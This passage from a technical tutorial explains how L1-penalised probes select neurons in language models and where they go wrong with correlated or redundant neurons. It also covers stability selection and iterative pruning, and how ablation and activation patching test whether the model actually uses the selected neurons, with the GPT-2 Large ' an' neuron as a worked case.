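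The comparison may understate what L1 can do, because the first filter removed neurons with small mean differences, keeping only 1,024 of 16,384 neurons in each layer of Pythia 6.9B. Such a filter can discard neurons like neuron 3 in the invented example, which has a small mean difference but is useful alongside neuron 1. Optimal sparse probing chose from even fewer neurons and often ran out of time, so its results were not always optimal.

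The study also describes adaptive thresholding but doesn't include it in its comparison. This method fits an elastic-net probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest coefficients, refits on them, and repeats with a smaller number each time. With each refit, the coefficients of the remaining neurons can adjust to compensate for the discarded ones. A single L1 ranking doesn't allow this adjustment, so a neuron that seems redundant alongside thirty others keeps its low rank even if most of those thirty are then discarded.

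Fan and colleagues compared the lists of neurons that different methods produced, using dimensions of layer outputs in BERT and two similar models. In BERT, the top neurons ranked by L1 and elastic net overlapped by up to 64%. The mean-difference list shared 66% of its neurons with the elastic-net list and 55% with the L1 list, while random lists overlapped with the others by less than 3%. The ridge list overlapped with any other list by at most 29%.

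Mean difference, L1 and the elastic net are less independent than they look, because the first neuron to enter an L1 probe is the one with the largest mean difference. Some of the overlap between their results therefore follows from the algebra. The study describes the three as methodologically diverse and treats agreement between methods as evidence that a neuron matters. Agreement shows that the list does not depend on the details of one method, but all the methods can be wrong together if the examples differ in topic.

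A more recent comparison found much less agreement. Cavus and colleagues fitted L1 and L2 probes to the same Gemma 3 4B features and compared the L1 list with an equally long list of the top L2 neurons. The lists shared one neuron out of ten on general quiz questions, two out of eight on biomedical questions and none out of four on web-search questions. Which neurons are selected, and how many, therefore depends heavily on the penalty. The L1 neurons may still be useful, since some disagreement is expected when L2 spreads weight over correlated neurons and L1 tends to pick a few of them.

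None of these comparisons includes L0 masking, which penalises the number of neurons instead of the size of their coefficients. It multiplies each activation by a gate $m_j$ and minimises the expected loss plus $\lambda$ times the expected number of open gates, $\sum_j P(m_j \neq 0)$. During training the gates are random, with some chance of being exactly 0 or 1, which makes the expected count smooth enough for gradient descent. L0 masking avoids the shrinkage of L1, but the problem is no longer convex. Two runs can keep different neurons, and no simple condition, like $|g_j| \le \lambda$ for the lasso, can show that either run found the best set.

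## Correlated, redundant and shared neurons

The neurons an L1 probe selects can together separate the two tokens about as well as the penalty allows. The list is much weaker evidence about the neurons missing from it. In the invented example, neuron 2 was missing even though it carried information about the tokens, and a real MLP layer can contain many such neurons.

### Copies of the same neuron

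Suppose that the layer also contains an exact copy of neuron 1, which had a coefficient of 1.79 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The probe's predictions depend only on the sum of the two coefficients, so they are the same whether the coefficients are 1.79 and 0, 0 and 1.79, or 1 and 0.79. These splits also have the same loss and the same penalty of 0.179, so the lasso has no unique solution. The penalty is larger only if the two coefficients have opposite signs. For example, coefficients of 2.79 and −1 give the same predictions but a penalty of 0.379.

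A ridge penalty splits the weight equally between two identical neurons, because the sum of squares for a given total is smallest when the two coefficients are equal. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that any strictly convex penalty gives identical features identical coefficients. The L1 penalty is convex but not strictly convex, and it is the same for every split of that total in which the coefficients have the same sign.

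When two neurons are exact copies, the solver affects whether the probe selects one or both. Proximal gradient descent that starts from zero gives both copies the same update at every step, so it selects both. Coordinate descent with exact updates adjusts the first copy's coefficient until the slope of the unpenalised loss with respect to it has size $\lambda$. The slope for the second copy then has the same size, so its coefficient stays at zero. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) gives an example with ten features in which one algorithm selected features 1 to 4 and another selected only 1 to 3, at the same $\lambda$.

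He also shows that all solutions at a given $\lambda$ make the same predictions and have the same total absolute weight, and that no feature has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative one in another. If the features come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one, however many features there are. This also holds for the logistic loss.

Exact ties between neurons should be rare because activations are nearly continuous, but they occur in a reading comparison in Pythia's first MLP layer. Each neuron there has a single value on token A and a single value on token B. After standardising, all the neurons whose two values differ are identical up to sign, so the lasso could select any of them.

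A unique solution can still be unstable when two neurons are nearly identical. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, studied a linear model with an important hidden variable, two equally good noisy measurements of it and a third, weaker feature. They proved that, with high probability in large samples, the lasso path selects one of the two measurements first, then the weaker feature before the other measurement. Each measurement is equally likely to be selected first. A probe fitted to newly collected examples could therefore replace one neuron on the list with its near-copy, even though the language model is unchanged.

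Now suppose that the copy's activations are 0.9 times neuron 1's and are not rescaled. The copy's slope $g_j$ is then also 0.9 times neuron 1's, so the copy, like neuron 2, does not enter at any positive $\lambda$. It would need a coefficient 11% larger than neuron 1's to have the same effect, which would make the penalty 11% higher. L1 therefore gives all the weight to neuron 1, while ridge gives neuron 1 and the copy coefficients in the ratio 1 to 0.9.

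The smaller copy carries the same information as neuron 1. If we deleted neuron 1 and refitted at the same $\lambda$, the copy would give the predictions that neuron 1 gives at $\lambda/0.9$. The copy may matter more to the model than neuron 1 does, since its effect on the residual stream also depends on its output weights, which the probe does not use. Standardising makes the two neurons identical and restores the tie.

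### An irrelevant neuron that more data does not remove

Near-copies cause the lasso to omit useful neurons, and correlations can also cause it to include a useless one. For example, suppose neurons 1 and 2 are relevant and uncorrelated with each other, while neuron 3 has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three have variance 1. To keep the algebra simple, the target is a number equal to the sum of neurons 1 and 2 plus noise, and the lasso's loss is half the mean squared error.

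Suppose that the lasso had selected only neurons 1 and 2, both with positive coefficients. The penalty would hold each one's average product with the remaining errors at $\lambda$. With unlimited data, neuron 3's average product with the same errors would be

$$0.6\lambda + 0.6\lambda = 1.2\lambda.$$

This is above $\lambda$, so neuron 3 must have a nonzero weight. The table shows the solutions with unlimited data.

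| $\lambda$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

Neuron 3 enters first, at $\lambda = 1.2$, and its coefficient is non-zero at every smaller positive $\lambda$, so no choice of $\lambda$ gives the right list. A coefficient on neuron 3 can partly replace coefficients on both other neurons, so under a strong penalty it improves the fit most for its size. Once neurons 1 and 2 are in the fit, neuron 3 compensates for some of the shrinkage in their coefficients.

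Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call the general requirement the irrepresentable condition. Let $C_{11}$ be the matrix of correlations among the relevant features and $C_{21}$ the matrix of correlations between the irrelevant features and the relevant ones. If $s$ contains the signs of the true coefficients, the condition is that every entry of

$$\big|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,s\,\big|$$

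is below 1. In the example $C_{11}$ is the identity matrix, so the expression is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. With correlations of 0.4 it would be 0.8, and the lasso would find the right pair given enough data. Zhao and Yu proved that, with a fixed number of features and a growing sample, the condition is sufficient for the lasso to find the right features and signs, and, apart from a technicality, also necessary.

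The signs of the true coefficients also matter. If neuron 1 counts towards A and neuron 2 towards B, the sum is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the lasso leaves neuron 3 out. Zhao and Yu demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated examples and weights of two thirds instead of 0.6. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant feature first and never dropped it. When they were −2 and 3, the lasso excluded it at a suitable $\lambda$.

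The condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of relevant features grows. It is guaranteed to hold if every correlation is smaller in absolute value than $1/(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of relevant features. For ten relevant neurons this limit is about 0.05. Zhao and Yu also tested the condition on random correlation matrices. With 8 features, one of them relevant, every matrix met it. With 256 features, 19.5% met it when 32 were relevant, and none did when 64 were. Activations in an MLP layer do not have random correlations, so these percentages do not carry over, but having few relevant neurons clearly helps.

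For a logistic probe the sums are only a guide, because examples on which the probe is uncertain count for more in the relevant correlations. A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes a true set of features that generate the label. In a reading comparison the token produces the activations instead, so the "right" neurons can only mean those with non-zero coefficients in the best linear predictor. Neuron 3 is irrelevant by that standard, but it predicts the target better by itself than either of the others does, so someone trying to understand the layer might well want to look at it.

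Cutting off small coefficients and refitting helps in this example if the penalty is weak. At $\lambda = 0.1$, neuron 3's coefficient is a twelfth of the others', so a cut-off would remove it, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ the same rule would keep neuron 3 before the others. The adaptive lasso automates this by fitting twice, with each feature's penalty in the second fit inversely proportional to the size of its coefficient in the first. After a first fit at $\lambda = 0.1$, neuron 3 would have twelve times the penalty of the other two and would stay out of the model. According to *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012), both methods can often improve selection under much less restrictive conditions than the irrepresentable condition.

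### Keeping correlated neurons together with an elastic net

The elastic net's penalty is strictly convex, so exact copies enter together with equal coefficients. Zou and Hastie call this the grouping effect and give a bound for features that are similar but not identical. With a squared loss, features of unit length and an L2 penalty of $\lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$, two features with correlation $\rho$ and non-zero coefficients of the same sign satisfy

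$$\frac{|w_i - w_j|}{\sum_k |y_k|} \le \frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}.$$

The square root is 1 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.14 at $\rho = 0.99$, so near-copies must have similar coefficients unless $\lambda_2$ is small. Zhou (2013) showed in *On grouping effect of elastic net* that the bound also holds for coefficients of different signs.

The grouping effect requires a large enough L2 penalty. With a total penalty of $\lambda_1|w| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2 w^2$ per neuron, the 0.9-scale copy gets a nonzero weight only if $\lambda_2 w_1$ is more than a ninth of $\lambda_1$, where $w_1$ is the original neuron's weight. A very small L2 penalty would make the solution unique but still leave the copy out.

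A larger $\lambda_2$ makes the elastic net less like a joint fit. Zou and Hastie show that as $\lambda_2$ grows, the solution, corrected for the extra shrinkage, approaches separate soft thresholding of each feature's own regression coefficient. For two tokens, this amounts to ranking standardised neurons by their mean difference. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that the mean-difference list shared more neurons with the elastic-net list than with the L1 list. The elastic net therefore doesn't solve the problem in the last example, where an irrelevant neuron has the largest correlation with the target.

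The grouping effect makes the list of selected neurons longer and requires choosing a second penalty strength. The coefficients also shrink twice, but refitting on the selected neurons corrects this.

### Repeating the selection on subsamples

Stability selection measures how much the list of selected neurons depends on the particular examples. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, draw random subsamples of half the data, run the lasso on each and record how often it selects each feature. They keep the features whose selection frequency reaches a cut-off for at least one $\lambda$ tried. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) reports their advice to use 100 subsamples and a cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9. For a two-token probe, each subsample should contain half the documents.

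Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 samples of a bacterium, each with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so selecting any shuffled gene was a mistake. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were unshuffled.

The method also comes with a bound on the expected number of false selections $V$. If the lasso selects $q$ features on average from a total of $p$, and the cut-off is $\tau$, then

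$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\tau - 1)\,p}.$$

With 2,048 neurons and an average of 20 selected, the bound is 0.24 false selections at a cut-off of 0.9 and 0.98 at a cut-off of 0.6. The bound assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to select any useless feature. The second assumption is doubtful for neurons, because the lasso is much more likely to select a useless neuron that correlates with useful ones. In the three-neuron example, it would select neuron 3 in nearly every large subsample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomised lasso, a variant that also varies the penalty on each feature at random, can find the right features even when the ordinary lasso's condition fails.

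A cut-off on selection frequency can also remove neurons because they have near-copies. If the lasso selects only one of two near-identical neurons in each subsample, each is selected about 50% of the time, and a cut-off of 60% removes both. With ten near-copies, the frequency falls to about 10%. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations of ten proxies for a strong hidden signal, ten weaker signals and 80 noise features. Each proxy was a better predictor than any weaker signal or noise feature, yet many of the weaker signals were selected more often than the proxies.

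They group correlated features first, then count the subsamples in which the lasso selects at least one member of a group. A pair of near-copies then scores close to 100%. However, someone has to choose the groups, and a group's score does not show which member the model relies on. The selection frequencies of individual neurons are still useful, because two highly correlated neurons that are each selected in about 50% of subsamples are probably substitutes.

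### Removing the selected neurons and refitting

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe may miss important neurons that are redundant within the probing dataset, and that finding them all requires iterative pruning. This means fitting the probe, removing the selected neurons from the data and fitting again, until the remaining neurons no longer separate the tokens.

In the original invented example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the first fit selects neuron 1 and classifies 90% of the examples correctly. After we remove neuron 1, the second fit selects neuron 2, which no penalty would have selected while neuron 1 was present, and accuracy is 75%. After we remove both, the third fit selects no neurons at this $\lambda$, though a weaker penalty would select neuron 3 and give 55% accuracy. Neuron 2 is therefore only a partial substitute for neuron 1, since an exact copy would have kept accuracy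 at 90%.

Removal can go on for too long. In BERT experiments by Fan and colleagues, 100 random neurons reached 92% accuracy, so later rounds on a wide layer will keep finding combinations that work. Each round therefore needs a comparison with the same number of neurons chosen at random from those that remain. Removal also hides neurons, such as neuron 3, that are useful mainly in combination with those already removed.

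A faster way to find ties and close substitutes is to list the excluded neurons whose $|g_j|$ in the first fit is above, say, $0.9\lambda$. The 0.9-scale copy is right at this limit. Neuron 2, at $0.625\lambda$, is well below it, so this check would miss it and does not replace refitting.

There is some indirect evidence for such redundancy. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off single neurons that tracked facts about people, the model's ability to state those facts changed very little. They thought that either other neurons could compensate for the missing one, or the model had already computed the fact in an earlier layer.

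### Interpreting a probe that needs several neurons

If no single neuron separates A from B well but four together do, the neurons may be noisy copies, so that adding them averages out the noise. Another possible explanation is superposition, as with the "social security" neurons, each of which fires on many unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues point out that composition, in which the label combines several finer features, gives the same accuracies.

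Neurons can combine as a union or an intersection. The study found separate neurons in Pythia 6.9B for different kinds of athlete. A probe for athletes in general could add these neurons together, forming a union, since an athlete needs to match only one of them. A living female soccer player is an intersection of three properties. The study found neurons for gender, being alive and playing soccer, which could identify such players only in combination.

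Checking which neurons fire together separates some of these cases. The check needs the examples of A and also a sample of ordinary text.

| Explanation | On examples of A | In ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies | Fire together | Fire together |
| Superposition | Fire together | Mostly fire separately, on unrelated things |
| Intersection | Fire together | Often fire separately, each on a recognisable property |
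| Union | Mostly fire one at a time | Mostly fire one at a time, each on a recognisable property |

A union is the easiest to recognise because its neurons almost never fire together. For example, only one of the athlete neurons fires for each athlete. If three neurons instead fired independently, each on a third of the A examples, any two would fire together on about a ninth of them.

Correlations between neurons need to be measured within the examples of A, because across A and B together, any two neurons that separate the tokens are correlated, even if they have nothing else in common. If each neuron's averages on the two tokens differ by four standard deviations, and the neurons are independent within each token, their correlation in a balanced dataset is $16/(16+4) = 0.8$. They would look like near-copies, but their correlation within A alone is zero.

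The L1 penalty can also make the selected neurons look like a union. Neurons 1 and 3 in the invented example never fire together, but that is partly why the lasso selected both. The check is more reliable if it includes the substitutes from later rounds of removal, or the neurons on an elastic-net list.

Co-firing can't distinguish superposition from an intersection of two broader features. Suppose a probe for a coming " an" selects one neuron that fires before noun phrases and another that fires when the context suggests a word with an initial vowel sound. They fire together before " an" and often separately elsewhere, as two neurons in superposition would. To tell the two cases apart, one has to read the contexts that activate each neuron by itself and judge whether they share a theme.

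Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a neuron has one meaning or several is partly subjective. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons plausibly has one meaning, and a neuron that fires on dice and poetry has two, but many cases lie in between. The labels in the probing dataset can also be misleading. The researchers averaged the athlete neurons' activations for each token in the vocabulary and found that most responded to anything connected with their sport, while the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

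The number of neurons a probe needs can also depend on the size of the model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model may have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron has a clearer meaning. These tests also assume that the relevant neurons are in one layer, but models almost certainly combine features across layers.

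### Comparing neurons with random directions

A short list of neurons is more meaningful if an equally short list of arbitrary directions would separate the classes less well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took the activations for their compound-word dataset from four early layers of Pythia 1B and multiplied them by random square matrices. Each resulting coordinate is a random weighted sum of all 8,192 neurons in the layer. The transformation loses no information, so a linear probe on all the coordinates could separate the classes as well as before.

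They then selected the 100 coordinates with the largest mean differences in each version, trained a probe on each one alone and compared the 50 best. The neurons had higher F1 scores than the random coordinates, whose scores they averaged over five random matrices. For most word pairs, one to five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also scored well.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured logistic loss on test data as the number of coordinates grew. Probes on neurons generally had lower loss than probes on random coordinates. The loss fell steadily up to a certain number of neurons, then levelled off. They suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a feature. That number can be much higher than the minimum needed for nearly perfect classification, because a wider gap between the feature and everything else makes the feature easier for later layers to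 use. A list of neurons chosen for accuracy alone may therefore be too short.

The result is good evidence that neurons are better than arbitrary directions for these word pairs. The authors think it understates the advantage because the task was easy. The result does not show that neurons are the best directions available, since a random sum of thousands of neurons is a weak baseline.

To run the same comparison for any two tokens, one rotates the activations at random, standardises the new coordinates and refits the whole L1 path. If the rotated probe reaches the same held-out accuracy with equally few coefficients, the short list in the neuron basis is no evidence that individual neurons matter. A reading comparison in Pythia's first layer would fail this test, because tokens A and B each produce a single activation vector there, and almost any direction separates two points.

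## Testing whether the model uses the selected neurons

An L1 probe selects neurons by their activations, but a neuron affects the rest of the model only through its output weights. Neuron $j$ adds the vector $a_j o_j$ to the residual stream, where $a_j$ is its activation and $o_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. If we set $o_j$ to zero, the neuron can no longer affect the model's output, but its activations stay the same and the probe still selects it.

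Milder versions of that case are easy to imagine. A selected neuron may write in a direction that has little to do with the choice between A and B, respond to a choice that an earlier layer has already made, or merely correlate with the neurons that affect the choice. The probe's loss does not contain the output weights, so a better penalty or a larger dataset cannot rule these cases out.

In a prediction comparison, it is natural to measure a neuron's influence by its effect on logit(A) − logit(B). Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. In a reading comparison, the token is already in the text, so we have to measure what the model predicts next. For the OPT neuron that fires on " school", that would be the probability of " district".

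### Encoded information and used information

Researchers usually judge a list of neurons by training a probe on those neurons and measuring its accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) identified two problems with this method. The accuracy depends on the quality of both the probe and the list, and the probe can use information that the model does not.

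They studied multilingual BERT and XLM-R, two models trained on text in many languages. Their data covered 13 grammatical attributes, such as gender and tense, in nine languages. With three layers per model, this gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. Their "neurons" are the 768 dimensions of a word's representation at the output of a layer, not MLP neurons. They compared three ways of ranking them:

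- by the absolute weights of a linear probe, following Dalvi and colleagues
- by a Gaussian probe, which models the dimensions as normally distributed and adds whichever one helps most at each step
- by the difference between class means, which needs no probe

To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, they trained both the linear and the Gaussian probe on the top neurons from each ranking, its reverse, and a random order. In almost half of the 156 combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one probe did better with random or even reversed neurons than the other did with its own top neurons. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe was also more accurate on the Gaussian probe's neurons than on its own. A comparison between an L1 list and another list should therefore use the same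 kind of final probe for both.

For the second problem, Antverg and Belinkov changed the selected dimensions and checked which word the model produced. The model could see the original word and would normally reproduce it if the dimensions were left unchanged. A successful change alters only the attribute, for example by turning "makes" into "made" when the attribute is tense.

Setting dimensions to zero had little effect. In most combinations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words or punctuation. They then tried shifting each selected dimension towards its average for the other label:

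$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\big(\bar h_j^{\text{new}} - \bar h_j^{\text{old}}\big).$$

The multiplier $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top-ranked dimension and fell to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing the top 50 dimensions by mean difference made the model output a wrong word 1% of the time, and never the intended one, which was the right word with the other gender. Shifting the same 50 dimensions made it output a wrong word 49% of the time, including the intended word in 37% of all cases.

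The table shows the share of intended changes at the point where shifting more dimensions stopped helping, with the number of dimensions in brackets.

| Attribute and layer in multilingual BERT | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

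Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of neurons and found that the mean-difference ranking was usually the weakest when judged by probe accuracy. In multilingual BERT, however, it usually produced the most intended changes with the fewest dimensions. In XLM-R, it was about level with the linear probe. They conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

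The conclusion is sound, but this comparison favours ranking by mean difference. Each dimension's shift is a multiple of its mean difference, so selecting the dimensions with the largest mean differences automatically produces the largest shifts. The top-ranked dimension also moves by eight times its mean difference, probably well beyond its normal range. The contrast between zeroing and shifting is more convincing because it uses the same 50 dimensions. It shows that zeroing neurons can miss information that the model uses.

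### Reading the direct effect from the weights

The cheapest test needs no change to the model. At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one logit per token. Let $u_{\text{A}}$ and $u_{\text{B}}$ be the vectors in that matrix for the two tokens. The residual stream is a sum that includes $a_j o_j$, so the neuron's direct contribution to logit(A) − logit(B) is

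$$d_j = \frac{a_j}{s}\; o_j \cdot (u_{\text{A}} - u_{\text{B}}).$$

Here $s$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream on that example. The formula assumes that $u_{\text{A}}$ and $u_{\text{B}}$ already include the normalisation's other fixed operations, such as its learned scaling of each coordinate.

As an invented example, take a residual stream with three dimensions, $u_{\text{A}} = (1, 0.5, 0)$, $u_{\text{B}} = (0.2, 0.5, 1)$ and $s = 2$. Two neurons are active just before the model predicts the next token:

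| Neuron | Activation | Output weights | Added to logit(A) | Added to logit(B) | Direct effect $d_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Q | 5 | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | 1.375 | 1.425 | −0.05 |

For neuron P, the dot product of the output weights with $u_{\text{A}} - u_{\text{B}} = (0.8, 0, -1)$ is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and multiplying by 4/2 gives 0.6. This multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$. Neuron Q is more active and adds more to both logits, but it hardly affects the choice between A and B. Similarly, a neuron that raises the probability of any article before a noun phrase would add to the logits of both " a" and " an" but hardly affect the choice between them.

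A neuron's average effect in one context doesn't show whether it helps to tell two contexts apart. If P always had an activation of 4, it would favour A by 0.6 in both contexts. If it averages 4 before A and 1 before B, and $s$ stays at 2, its effect differs between the two contexts by $(4-1) \times 0.3/2 = 0.45$. This difference is more useful for an L1 list than the average effect because it combines the gap in mean activation, which the probe can detect, with the output weights, which it can't. If it is negative, the neuron's direct effect opposes the distinction that the neuron helps the probe to make.

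Applying the same multiplication to the whole vocabulary shows which other tokens a neuron promotes. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raised the probability of most capitalised tokens and lowered that of most lowercase ones, as expected at the start of a new sentence. The lowercase tokens they raised most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses.

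This calculation leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output, so it is most informative for neurons near the end of the model. Even there, the weights show only what a neuron could do. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, collected neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, then changed their activations while the model judged whether statements were true. Some had no effect on the model's answer, and others pushed it away from the correct one.

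### Ablation and the value to put in its place

Ablation takes the later layers into account. For a prediction comparison, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on held-out examples of A and B, and record logit(A) − logit(B) for each.
2. Run it again, but replace the selected neuron's activation at the last token with a fixed value. Later layers then compute their outputs from the changed residual stream.
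3. Subtract the second logit difference from the first.
4. Repeat with neurons from the same layer that the probe did not select, including some that are equally active.

Gurnee and colleagues set single neurons to zero on every token and measured the rise in the model's loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token. Removing a neuron that fires on French text raised the loss on French by 8% in Pythia 70M but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons and showed an effect 40 times smaller, though two models are too few to establish a rule. Removing the Pythia 1B neuron that fires on "return" only in Go code increased the loss on Go and left other contexts nearly unaffected.

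Zero is a reasonable replacement for these neurons' activations because the neurons are nearly inactive outside their own context. A neuron that is always active may never take the value zero, and an abnormal value can reduce performance in ways unrelated to what the neuron does. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore replaces each activation with the one from an alternative run of the model instead of with zero.

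*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two lettered options. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the correct letter's lead over the other letter by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the same 12 activations with their values from other questions also had almost no effect, even when the other question's correct answer was the opposite letter.

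The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons therefore removed a nearly constant signal that strengthened the model's preference for the correct letter but contained no detectable information about which letter that was. An L1 probe would be unlikely to select such neurons, because their averages barely differ between the two labels. Zeroing has the opposite weakness to probing, because it can find neurons that affect the model's answer but don't distinguish A from B.

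Even when a neuron does distinguish A from B, zeroing it can affect the two tokens unequally. For example, say a neuron averages 3 before A and 1 before B, and higher values favour A. Replacing its activation with the midpoint, 2, removes the difference and reduces the evidence for the correct token equally in both contexts. Replacing it with 0 moves an A example by three units, past the usual value for B. It moves a B example by only one unit, in the direction that makes B more likely, so the ablation helps the model on B examples. Ahmad and colleagues make the same point by placing every replacement value on a scale from the normal activation to the activation on a matched example of the other class. For two tokens, the average over equal numbers of A and B examples is therefore a better default than zero, and it is best to report the effect on each token separately.

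A good ablation should also leave other predictions unchanged. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tested this in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles, using boards where two cells each had only one possible digit. Replacing the activations of the neuron or neurons for one cell with their averages lowered the logit of that cell's correct digit by 11.4 and raised the logit for the other cell by 0.66. The equivalent test for " a" and " an" is whether ablating a neuron changes the choice of article without damaging predictions where no article follows.

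### Activation patching between matched prompts

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a chosen second prompt. The two prompts should be as similar as possible and lead the model to predict different tokens. They should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. One first runs the model on the prompt that leads to A and saves the activations. Then one runs it on the prompt that leads to B, but inserts a saved activation at the corresponding position. With $D$ for logit(A) − logit(B), the share of the difference that the patch recovers is

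$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{B prompt}}}{D_{\text{A prompt}} - D_{\text{B prompt}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the patch fully restores the preference for A, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it pushes the model further towards B. Patching a neuron that has the same activation in both prompts changes nothing, so the constant neurons in Yavuz's first experiment would score close to zero.

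Ahmad and colleagues' task is close to a comparison of two tokens, since the model has to answer "true" or "false". Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In Llama 3 8B, they gave a single MLP neuron the activation it had on the partner statement. The correct answer's lead, summed over the true and false statements, fell 53%, from 7.78 to 3.67 logits. In Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, swapping the activations of two neurons reduced the lead by 54% to 57%.

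The authors first noticed these neurons because they separate true and false statements most sharply. An L1 probe selects neurons by much the same criterion, so a search based on separation can find neurons that the model relies on heavily. We can't tell from this result how often such a search succeeds, because the paper reports only the neurons that passed the causal test, not every neuron that separated the statements.

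Patching every neuron in a large model one at a time takes many runs. Yavuz first estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying the difference between its two activations by the gradient of the logit difference. This takes only a few runs for all the neurons. He then patched the 300 most promising ones individually. An L1 list of ten neurons is short enough to patch directly, but the estimate can still help find neurons that the probe missed.

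### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

A project that began at a 48-hour hackathon found a neuron for the choice between " a" and " an" in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that produces one token at a time. The researchers wanted to know how the model chooses " an" before it has produced the next word. They had trouble finding any prompt for which " an" was the most likely token, so they switched from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large, where they found a prompt about someone who picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree "and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the sentence about the pear, continuations such as "picked up" were more likely.

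The researchers first applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer. The preference for " an" over " a" jumped after the MLP in layer 31, counting from zero. They then replaced "apple" with "lemon" in the prompt, which made the model predict " a", and patched activations from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt. Patching the whole layer 31 MLP recovered 49% of the logit difference. Neurons in the same MLP layer do not affect each other, so the researchers could patch them separately. Neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the net contribution of the layer's other neurons was close to zero, although some may have helped and others hindered.

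A single pair of prompts can't show what the neuron does elsewhere, so the researchers ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The model's top prediction was " an" more often when the neuron's activation was higher, and always at the highest activations. The relationship was noisy, which suggests that other neurons also contribute.

The neuron's output weights are consistent with this. The researchers took the dot product of these weights with each token's vector, and " an" had the highest value. No other neuron had as high a value for " an", though a few were fairly high. A similar search for other tokens gave mixed results. The neuron it found for " though" also promotes " however", and its activation predicted the model's use of " though" much less reliably than the first neuron's activation predicted " an". Activation and prediction were strongly related in the five best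 pairs of neuron and token, which were chosen so that each strongly matched the other and little else.

One commenter asked how the researchers had chosen this task, since anyone who tries many simple contrasts will eventually find one with a neat answer. The researchers replied that it was the first contrast they had investigated. They also agreed that the patching result applied only to that prompt, and said this was why they had examined the wider text and the output weights.

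Another commenter questioned the dot product because the scale of a neuron's output weights can be somewhat arbitrary. A model could have larger input weights and smaller output weights and still compute nearly the same thing. The researchers answered that the dot product determines the effect on the logits, but agreed that the input weights deserved attention too. Such rescaling is not exact in GPT-2, which uses GeLU, but it is exact in gated MLP layers. If we double the weights that compute $u_j$ in $\sigma(g_j)\,u_j$ and halve the neuron's output weights, the model's output doesn't change. Multiplying the dot product by the activation, as in the formula for $d_j$, solves the problem because the activation doubles when the dot product halves.

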